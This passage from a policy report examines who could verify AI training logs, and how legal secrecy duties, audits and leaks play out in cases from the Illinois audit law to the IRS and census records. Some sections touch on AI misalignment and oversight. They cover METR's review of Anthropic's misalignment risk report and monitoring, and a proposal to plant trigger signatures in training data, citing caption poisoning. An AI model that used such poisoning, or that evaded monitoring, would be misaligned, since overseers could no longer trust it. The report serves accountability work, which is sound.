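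xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets. It said that forcing it to publish them would be a taking under *Monsanto* and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not identified any dataset or method different enough from its competitors' to deserve protection as a trade secret.

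xAI's argument would be much weaker against a regulator that inspected the same information in secret, because a trade secret keeps most of its value if competitors never see it. California never promised xAI secrecy, which separates the case from the middle period in *Monsanto*. On the other hand, the law covers systems that developers had released before it existed, so they could not have known its terms when they trained those systems.

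Anyone can read a public summary of training data, and it reveals little about any individual. But readers can't check the summary without the data, and a photographer can't learn from a list of sources whether a particular picture is in the dataset. A regulator with confidential access could compare the summary with the training log and announce only whether they agree. The EU could use the AI Act for this, since it requires a public summary and lets the Commission request more information in confidence.

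### China's inspectors

China's rules come closest to an explicit version of the proposal. Article 19 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, requires a company under inspection to explain its labelling rules, how its algorithms work, and the source, size and types of its training data. It must also give the inspectors the technical and data support they need. The inspectors, and any outside institutions that help them, must keep state secrets, trade secrets, personal privacy and personal information confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act doesn't list personal information separately, and leaves it mainly to data protection law.

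Companies that offer the public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical standard from February 2024, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. The company can do these checks itself or hire someone else to do them.

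This is a check for banned content, and a sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how much the dataset contains. The sample would be almost useless for finding one person's file, because the chance of it including a particular item from a dataset of a billion is four in a million. The assessment also doesn't test whether the model was trained on the dataset.

The secrecy duty forbids inspectors from leaking data or passing it on unlawfully, but the state can still use the data in any way Chinese law allows. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A foreign developer would have good reason to worry about handing over its weights, and few foreign courts would accept the inspection's result as independent.

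### The bills before the US Congress

Three proposals before Congress in late 2026 would create a dedicated US regulator for the most advanced AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up the regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

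The power to test a finished model doesn't necessarily include the power to read its training log. For checking training logs, the most important parts of any final law will be those that determine whether evaluators can demand the training data and checkpoints, and whether outside experts must follow the same secrecy rules as federal staff. A practical advantage of the SAFE AI Act's approach is that evaluators working inside the company could replay a segment on its own computers without taking a copy of the data away. But they would depend on those computers, as the news organisations did in OpenAI's sandbox, and might grow too friendly with the company's staff.

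### Would a regulator be a good verifier?

A regulator can spread its costs over many cases. A court has to find an expert and arrange secure computers for each lawsuit, while a regulator could train a team once and use it for years. It could also measure the normal hardware noise on common types of chip and reuse the results to set fair tolerances. The accuser doesn't need to pay. The AI Office can recover the full cost of an investigation under Article 75a from a company that has broken the rules, which could include the cost of a replay. If the replay matches the log, the public would presumably pay.

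Few regulators have such a team now. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The 2026 amendment says the office should receive "adequate resources" but gives no figure. The office can hire outside experts, and some American states have begun to require private audits instead. A regulator that depends on outsiders for every technical judgement would have trouble noticing their mistakes.

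Political control is a problem even for a regulator with enough engineers. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes Europe's AI industry. The FTC was designed to be independent, but President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct. His administration has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, so publishers might not trust its agencies to check the companies' logs. A developer in conflict with the government might fear bias against it. European data protection authorities have stronger guarantees of independence, though their governments still control their budgets.

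Developers also have reason to fear that a regulator will use a training log for purposes other than verification. A data protection authority looking for a medical record might find thousands of pirated books. Laws differ on how regulators may use or share what they find. The AI Office can use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. But Article 74 requires national authorities to report to competition authorities each year any information that may be relevant to competition law, and Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The FTC can pass what it receives to other law enforcement agencies. Sharing can expose wrongdoing, but each transfer creates another copy that could leak, and that risk makes developers less willing to cooperate.

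A stricter rule would let the regulator use the log only to answer the question it had asked, with an exception for serious crimes. That would reassure developers and the people whose data is involved, but some violations would go unpunished. The rule would make most sense when a developer offers a log voluntarily. A regulator that already suspects a violation and has the power to demand the log has less reason to accept such a limit.

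A regulator's greatest advantage is that it can act before training starts, while a court usually gets involved afterwards. A regulator with the power to make rules could require every large developer to commit to its dataset in advance, derive the random seed from that dataset as Choi and colleagues propose, and keep enough checkpoints for a replay. The developer would publish only hashes, so this would expose very little private data unless someone later had grounds to ask for the log. No law now in force in the EU, the United States or China appears to require this.

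## Can a private auditor or research institute act as the verifier?

A private auditor can usually read a training log only if the developer agrees. A court can order a company to produce records and a regulator can fine it for refusing, but an accounting firm or research institute normally has only the access its contract grants. That contract also creates the auditor's duty of secrecy, and the company being inspected often pays the auditor's fees. Courts and regulators may still rely on private auditors, because most of the people who know how to replay a large training run work outside government.

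### Getting access through a licence

A private party can gain some power over a developer by controlling something the developer wants. A publisher that licenses its archive for training could insist on the right to send in an auditor, much as many authors can have their publisher's royalty accounts audited. It has to do this before handing over the archive, because afterwards the developer has little reason to agree. The contract should also require the developer to commit to its dataset and keep its checkpoints, or the auditor may have nothing to replay.

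The data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed would have this kind of power over developers because they would need a licence to use its data. This would be true whether the trust checked their logs itself or hired private verifiers.

Before releasing the data, the trust would hide signatures in it. Each signature pairs an input with a secret answer, and a model trained on the data should give that answer when someone enters the input. This seems feasible because earlier researchers made a model give a particular image a caption they had chosen by altering only 0.01% of its training data. The trust could test a model by entering these inputs, without seeing the log or the weights. However, Chan and colleagues don't know whether anyone can make signatures that developers can't find or weaken.

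A developer could also train on its own data alongside the trust's and still pass the signature test. The trust would therefore replay parts of the log, and could check whether the model was suspiciously good for the amount of data the developer had requested.

Finally, the developer might submit one model for checking and release another. To prevent this, the trust would send a hash of the checked weights to the company that rents computers to the developer, and that company would refuse to run any other weights. If the developer owns its computers, the trust could give the released model secret, unusual inputs and compare its responses with those of the checked model. Chan and colleagues think the trust could do little if it never received the final weights. They also warn that the trust would lose bargaining power if developers learned to train on text written by other models.

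### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire private auditors, with audits starting in 2028. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, no other state had mandated independent safety audits of the most advanced models.

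Each year the auditor must check whether the developer has followed the law's safety rules. They require the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and avoid misleading statements about those risks. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models, but doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

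The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors, whom they also pay. A developer can drop an auditor after a critical report, or keep a friendly one indefinitely.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The law doesn't mention training logs or datasets, but an auditor could sometimes argue that it needs them. For example, if a developer's safety plan promises to remove instructions for making dangerous viruses from the training data, the auditor would have to examine the data to check that they were removed, and replay some segments of the training to check that the model trained on the cleaned version. A photographer's complaint wouldn't justify this access because it doesn't involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

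The law lets the developer require confidentiality, restrict copying and note-taking, and make the auditor work on its premises. The developer can impose these limits to protect cybersecurity, national security, public safety or its trade secrets, but the law doesn't list the privacy of the people in the data as a reason. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who leaks, so the developer would have to rely on its contract and other laws.

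The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. However, legislators exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so they presumably expected officials to obtain some.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. Under the deterrence formula that Xia and colleagues use, even a 95% chance of detection and punishment would deter a purely calculating developer only if it stood to gain less than about $19 million from the violation.

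### Audit standards

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for advanced AI. The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not what went into a particular training run.

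*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels for the most advanced developers, from short audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A standard for training logs would have to be more specific, with rules on tolerances, failed replays, how auditors choose segments, and how much of the training text they may read.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

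No private auditor seems to have published a check of a large commercial training log. The closest recent example is probably METR's work at the AI developer Anthropic. Reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read unpublished material and gave a public verdict on an argument about risk, but they did not check a training log.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers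 made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Readers couldn't see those examples, but they learned from the reviewers that the public version made the monitoring look too good.

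Readers had to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to trust that Anthropic had described its own evidence accurately. An auditor who read only a developer's summary of a training log would also have to trust the developer, and could easily miss a forgery.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team would have access like that of its own employees. It gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it can't publish, and said it would instead give evaluators deep access to its information. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic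 can still require some redactions but can no longer veto METR's conclusions.

Giving the reviewers better access didn't give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The result of a log check should be easier to publish, because a statement such as "all 60 segments matched" reveals almost nothing about the data, although an explanation of why one segment failed might reveal a lot.

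### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

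METR's record answers part of this criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a February 2026 report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's review of a later report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish either finding. METR also doesn't seem to need Anthropic's money, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

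Gyges is right about authority, however. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR has no legal power to stay if the company changes its mind. METR had earlier written, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A reviewer without legal power can still inform the public, but a developer accused of hiding data has a strong reason to end the review when the reviewer gets close to finding it.

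Commercial evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on its models. Accenture is big enough not to depend on that business, but it has an interest in Anthropic's reputation.

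### What Facebook's assessors missed

Private audits can go wrong even when a regulator orders them, as Facebook's privacy assessments show. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. A settlement finalised in 2012 required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval.

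While the order was in force, a researcher's quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. The researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, when the Guardian reported it. PwC still concluded, in its assessment for the two years to February 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public version of the assessment did not mention the transfer.

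In November 2018, the New York Times reported that PwC's 2013 assessment of Facebook had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether phone makers followed its rules on user data. Users didn't learn of this at the time because the finding was blacked out in the public copy.

The assessors' task was part of the problem. They had to judge whether Facebook had suitable controls and whether these worked, but they did not have to trace where users' data had gone, and they could rely heavily on what managers told them. An auditor of AI training could make the same mistake by certifying a developer's procedure for recording its data as sound without replaying any segments or comparing the log with download records.

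In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order. The order requires the assessor to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and not to rely primarily on management's word. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. Assessments under the old rules had been reassuring for years, so the stricter rules may explain the change, although one critical report doesn't prove it.

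### Ways to make auditors more independent

The most direct remedy is to stop the developer from choosing and paying its auditor. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, it is hard to say how much each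 one helped.

Illinois could copy much of this. Large developers there will already have to pay a share of what the state spends running the law, so a similar levy could fund a pool for auditors. Training logs are also better suited to repeat checks than risk assessments, on which experts can honestly disagree. Two auditors who replay the same segment on the same type of chip with the same software should get the same weights. If they don't, the regulator knows that one of them has made a mistake or lied.

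Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors. If only a handful of organisations can replay a large training run, and many of their staff used to work for developers or have friends who do, some assignments will have to go to people with a conflict of interest.

Rotation stops an auditor from getting too close to one client. US law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms can't use the same auditing organisation for more than ten years in a row. But when the evidence is private, each new firm is another place it could leak from. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Rotating the people within one firm would avoid some of that risk.

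Auditors would also be more careful if they had to pay for their mistakes. American investors can sue accountants who certified false figures in a share offering. The Illinois law gives no one a similar right to sue an AI auditor. But heavy liability might drive out small nonprofits, which couldn't pay a large judgment, and encourage the remaining firms to write reports so cautious that they contain little information. A sensible limit would hold auditors liable for claiming work they didn't do, such as a replay they never ran, but not for every forgery they missed.

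Licensing would let a government remove bad auditors without waiting for a lawsuit. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators to meet them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass that year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

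Developers who can choose among licensed auditors may still choose the most lenient one, and they have more reason to do so if its certificate protects them from lawsuits. The licensing authority would therefore need to repeat some of the auditors' replays itself, which requires chips and engineers that most governments lack.

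## How well do legal duties protect the data?

A judge's expert, a government inspector and a private auditor can all have a legal duty to keep a log secret. They can still leak it, but they can be punished if they do, and the injured party can seek a remedy, such as compensation or a court order against further disclosure. How well this protects the log depends on who might leak it and why.

### When a penalty is large enough

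The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, that the likelihood and size of a punishment affect how many people break the law. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a penalty will deter someone who cares only about the expected payoff if

P × F > G

P is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from the leak. Suppose a competitor offers one of the verifier's engineers $500,000 for the developer's mix of training data. If P is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to deter the leak. If P is 5%, it has to exceed $10 million, which is more than most engineers could pay. Prison and a ruined career also count towards F, so they can make up some of the difference.

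This is slightly stricter than the formula Xia and colleagues use for developers who cheat. At a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be four times the gain instead of three. Their formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain, but a leaker may well keep it.

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but people don't seem to respond that way. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research on crime, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) adds that how likely people think punishment is matters most, and that deterrence is an expensive way to get small improvements in behaviour. Much of this research is about ordinary crime, so it may not apply fully to professionals with careers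 to lose. Still, recording every file the verifier's staff open, and telling them it is recorded, probably prevents more leaks than doubling the maximum sentence.

Anonymous leaks are the hardest to deter. If 40 people could open a file and nobody recorded who did, an investigator may never prove a case against any of them. A competitor who buys a developer's data mix will also use it quietly, so the developer may never learn of the leak.

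### Insiders who leaked on purpose

People with access to confidential data may leak it to get a better job. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit created by Congress, inspects the auditors of public companies. It found problems in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm and who allegedly copied inspection plans to his own computer before leaving. Prosecutors said another official, Cynthia Holder, also passed information to KPMG before joining it in 2015, and later got more from a former colleague. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* that a third official leaked plans while looking for a job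 at KPMG.

KPMG learned from the plans which audits the PCAOB would inspect, and senior staff had the paperwork for those audits revised beforehand. The firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

In 2019 a jury convicted two of the participants of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced one to a year and a day in prison and the other to nine months. But in July 2023, in a *Motion Information Statement* to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, prosecutors conceded that the convictions could not stand. Wire fraud requires the theft of "property", and recent court decisions implied that inspection plans were not property because they were useful only for regulation. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported that the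 convictions of four others, who had pleaded guilty, were also thrown out. Holder, one of the four, had already served eight months.

A developer's data mix has commercial value, so a court would be more likely to treat it as property. But a verifier also has secrets, such as the list of segments it plans to replay, and these closely resemble the PCAOB's plans. A developer who saw the list before committing to a log could put all the false segments elsewhere and be sure to pass. A law on log checks should therefore make it a crime to leak any confidential information from a check, whether or not it counts as property.

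Some leakers are willing to accept the penalty. Charles Littlejohn worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, through the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Prosecutors said he had applied for the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns, according to Fortune (2026). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, he ran broad searches to hide what he was looking for, then uploaded the results to a private website to avoid IRS systems that detected large downloads. He gave Trump's returns to The New York Times, and later gave ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, the records of thousands of the country's wealthiest people.

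In January 2024 a judge gave Littlejohn five years in prison, the maximum, to deter anyone else who might feel "an obligation to break the law", the AP reported. Littlejohn told the court he had expected consequences, so a longer sentence might not have stopped him. An engineer who believes that a developer has robbed artists or built a dangerous model might likewise leak a log despite expecting punishment.

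The authorities took years to work out how many taxpayers the leak had affected. The IRS at first notified about 70,000, but the total eventually reached 405,427, about 89% of them businesses, according to Fox Business' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax returns*. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, saying that the firm had failed to protect the data (*Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*, 2026). Booz Allen replied that the crime had happened on government systems, which it could not monitor (Horsley, 2026). A verifier that uses contractors should decide in advance who will monitor them.

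Experts have broken protective orders for reasons of conscience too. In 2006 David Egilman, a doctor, was an expert for patients suing Eli Lilly over its antipsychotic Zyprexa. He had access to confidential company documents under a protective order, and arranged for James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, to subpoena them for an unrelated case. Gottstein passed them to The New York Times and others. In February 2007 Judge Jack Weinstein found that the two men had schemed to get around the order, and told the recipients to return the documents. But copies were already spreading online, and Weinstein declined to order websites to take them down, partly because he thought it would do little good. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle its claims.

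### Carelessness and break-ins

Becker's reasoning assumes that someone decides to leak for some gain, but people also leak data by accident. In 2012, during a patent fight between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm forgot to black out the secret terms of Apple's licences in an expert report and put the report where more than 50 Samsung employees could read it. Nokia, whose licence with Apple was one of those disclosed, said that a Samsung executive later mentioned the terms while negotiating with Nokia. The judge made the law firm pay more than $2 million in costs, but this couldn't undo the disclosure.

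A verifier can also do everything the law requires and still lose data to hackers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, learned of a break-in on February 11, 2025, when Microsoft noticed unusual activity in an administrative account. Someone had used the account to read the email of OCC executives and staff. TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* put the number of emails at around 150,000. That April, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The agency's acting head promised to fix "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back what they sent the agency electronically.

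Attackers have also breached the system that lawyers use to file documents in federal court. In August 2025, the U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* announced extra protection for confidential documents after "sophisticated and persistent" attacks on the system. The statement did not specify what the attackers had taken, but Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reported that they had reached sealed files. Breaches go back to at least 2020, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*.

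By late September, more than 20 courts had announced that nobody would be able to open sealed documents electronically (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*, 2025). The federal court for eastern Virginia began accepting sealed documents only on paper. A 13-terabyte log is too large to print, so the parties should keep it out of the filing system. But excerpts and expert reports would still have to go to the judge, and they would contain the passages the case is about.

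### Who can enforce the duty?

The developer is in the best position to enforce the duty, because it knows who received the log and can afford lawyers. It can sue a leaker for breach of contract or, in the United States, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court can forbid further use of the secret and award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the leak was wilful and malicious. But a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known, so a developer could win its case against the leaker and still be unable to stop competitors from using a secret they had read in the news.

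The Act has an exception for whistleblowers. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A developer therefore couldn't use the Act against a verifier who found evidence of a crime in the log and reported it this way.

The people whose data is in the log are much worse off, because they may not know that anyone has seen it. Federal law required the IRS to notify Littlejohn's victims "as soon as practicable", but it sent no notices until April 12, 2024, years after the leak and months after his sentencing, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The IRS had the victims' addresses, but a verifier with a log full of web pages would have no practical way to contact most of the people in it.

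Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, explained that the letters told taxpayers about section 7431 of the tax code. This section lets them claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even if they can't prove a financial loss. One disclosure for each of the 405,427 taxpayers would come to more than $405 million. But the government has to pay only if the leaker was its own officer or employee. Anyone else is personally liable, so whether the government has to pay for a contractor's leak depends on whether the contractor counts as an employee.

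The most prominent claim, Trump's $10 billion lawsuit against the IRS, did not settle the question because the two sides reached an agreement without litigating the case. In July 2026, Judge Kathleen Williams ruled that the lawsuit had been improper because the president controlled the agency he was suing, so "there was never a question as to who would prevail" (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *Judge Blasts Trump's 'Improper' $10 Billion Lawsuit Against IRS*).

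No similar law guarantees a minimum payment to people whose data leaks from a training log. In American federal courts, they would also have to show a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error. If a curious engineer read someone's medical record but didn't pass it on, that person might therefore have trouble suing.

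European law is more generous to people whose data is exposed. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of more than six million people. An organisation that loses data to hackers also has to prove that its security was adequate. If a breach poses a high risk to people, the organisation must tell them, or make a public announcement if contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort. A public announcement would do little to help people who didn't know that their data was in the log.

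### What data protection law requires before a check

In Europe, showing a verifier a log that contains personal data counts as using that data, so it needs a legal basis. A court or regulator can usually rely on its public duties. A private auditor would probably have to show that the check served a legitimate interest that outweighed the interests of the people the data describes. Health records and other sensitive data need a further justification, which a legal claim can provide. A voluntary audit has no obvious equivalent.

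The verifier must also see no more than it needs, because Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Sixty random segments of the OPEN-1B log contain about 28 billion tokens, so a verifier who wanted to take them away would have to explain why replaying them on the developer's premises wouldn't be enough. The same article requires appropriate security, restricts later use for other purposes, and forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

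The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to evidence in *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023). A Swedish building company and its customer disagreed about a bill, and the customer wanted to see the register of site workers that the company kept for tax purposes. The EU court held that a judge who orders someone to produce such a document must weigh the interests of the people named in it. The law firm Linklaters, in *The CJEU considers the application of the GDPR to civil litigation*, lists safeguards such as replacing names with codes, limiting public access, and forbidding other uses of the data. The Swedish Supreme Court eventually ordered the register to be produced with the workers' identity numbers blacked out.

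Blacking out parts of a training log would spoil the replay, but a verifier could have software replay the original text without showing it to anyone. People searching the data for a disputed work would see the results with names and numbers masked, and would unmask a passage only if it mattered to the case. This would take more work to set up, but it would expose far fewer people.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that gets personal data from someone else must normally tell the people concerned, usually within a month. There are exceptions if telling them would take disproportionate effort, or if the law requires the organisation to keep the data confidential as a matter of professional secrecy. A verifier's legal duty of secrecy, though meant to protect people, can therefore keep them from learning that it has their data.

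A check that sends data across borders has to meet more conditions. An American court order alone does not let a company send Europeans' data to the United States. The company needs an international agreement or another ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as a transfer that is necessary for a legal claim. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a developer who found a medical record on the web.

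### When a later law removes the promise

A government can also lift a duty of secrecy after people have relied on it. In 1910 President Taft promised that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering the census. During the First World War, officials used individual answers to prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that the officials argued Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law. Congress's secrecy rule for that census covered only businesses.

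A later law can also override a statute that protects data. The U.S. *Second War Powers Act* (1942) let the Commerce Secretary give census records to any government agency for use in the war, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". President Roosevelt's regulations required a written request that named the recipient and the purpose. Anyone who knowingly used the records for another purpose could go to prison for up to two years, so the records kept some legal protection, but not against the war uses that agencies had requested.

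On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Census Bureau supplied them within seven days. It had already provided neighbourhood figures that helped officials round up Japanese Americans in the western states and imprison them in camps. For decades, the bureau denied that it had handed over names. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that Anderson and Seltzer eventually found memos about the disclosure among the Commerce Department's papers. Nobody could be punished, because the disclosure was legal at the time. Congress restored the secrecy of census data in 1947.

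A government that held training logs could likewise let the police or intelligence services search them in another emergency. The surest protection is to delete the logs when the check is over, because the verifier then has nothing to hand over.

Copies held elsewhere can also fall outside a secrecy law. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed the government to demand the St. Regis Paper Company's own copies of its census forms. Congress reversed the decision the next year. A law on log checks should likewise cover a developer's own copies of any reports it writes for the verifier. But the training records themselves would have to stay available to other courts, or developers could use a check to hide evidence.

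### Secrets that stayed secret

A list of leaks makes legal duties look weaker than they are, because data that stays secret rarely makes the news. The IRS has handled more than a hundred million returns a year for decades, and prosecutors called Littlejohn's leak "unparalleled in the IRS's history". Smaller abuses are more common. The Government Accountability Office found that in the ten years to 2021 the IRS closed about 1,700 investigations of employees suspected of looking at tax records without permission, and confirmed a violation in roughly a quarter of them.

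The Census Bureau's later record differs from its wartime one. Its staff swear an oath of secrecy for life and face up to five years in prison if they break it. Outside researchers can use some confidential data at secure centres, but first need a background check and fingerprinting. Approval is expected to take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). Nobody can use a person's census answers as evidence in court without that person's consent. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the bureau did not have to release its address lists in response to lawsuits or public records requests, as the nonprofit Data Driven Detroit notes.

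Officials have resisted pressure to reveal data. Early in the twentieth century, a census director refused his own minister's order to show companies' answers to investigators, and the cabinet took the director's side. In the 1920s a congressional committee reportedly threatened to subpoena car makers' figures from Ethelbert Stewart, the head of the labour statistics agency. He replied that he would "burn them first". Statistical agencies have a practical reason to resist, because people who distrust them give false answers or none. The same reason would apply to a verifier who depends on developers volunteering their logs, but less so to a regulator who can demand them.

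Bank supervision has a longer history, but its record is harder to judge. Federal examiners have read banks' confidential records since the 1860s, but banks have to cooperate, so their cooperation is not evidence of trust. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave confidential documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. As in the KPMG case, the leak went to a former official who had taken a job at a supervised company. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid more than $86 million in penalties to two regulators.

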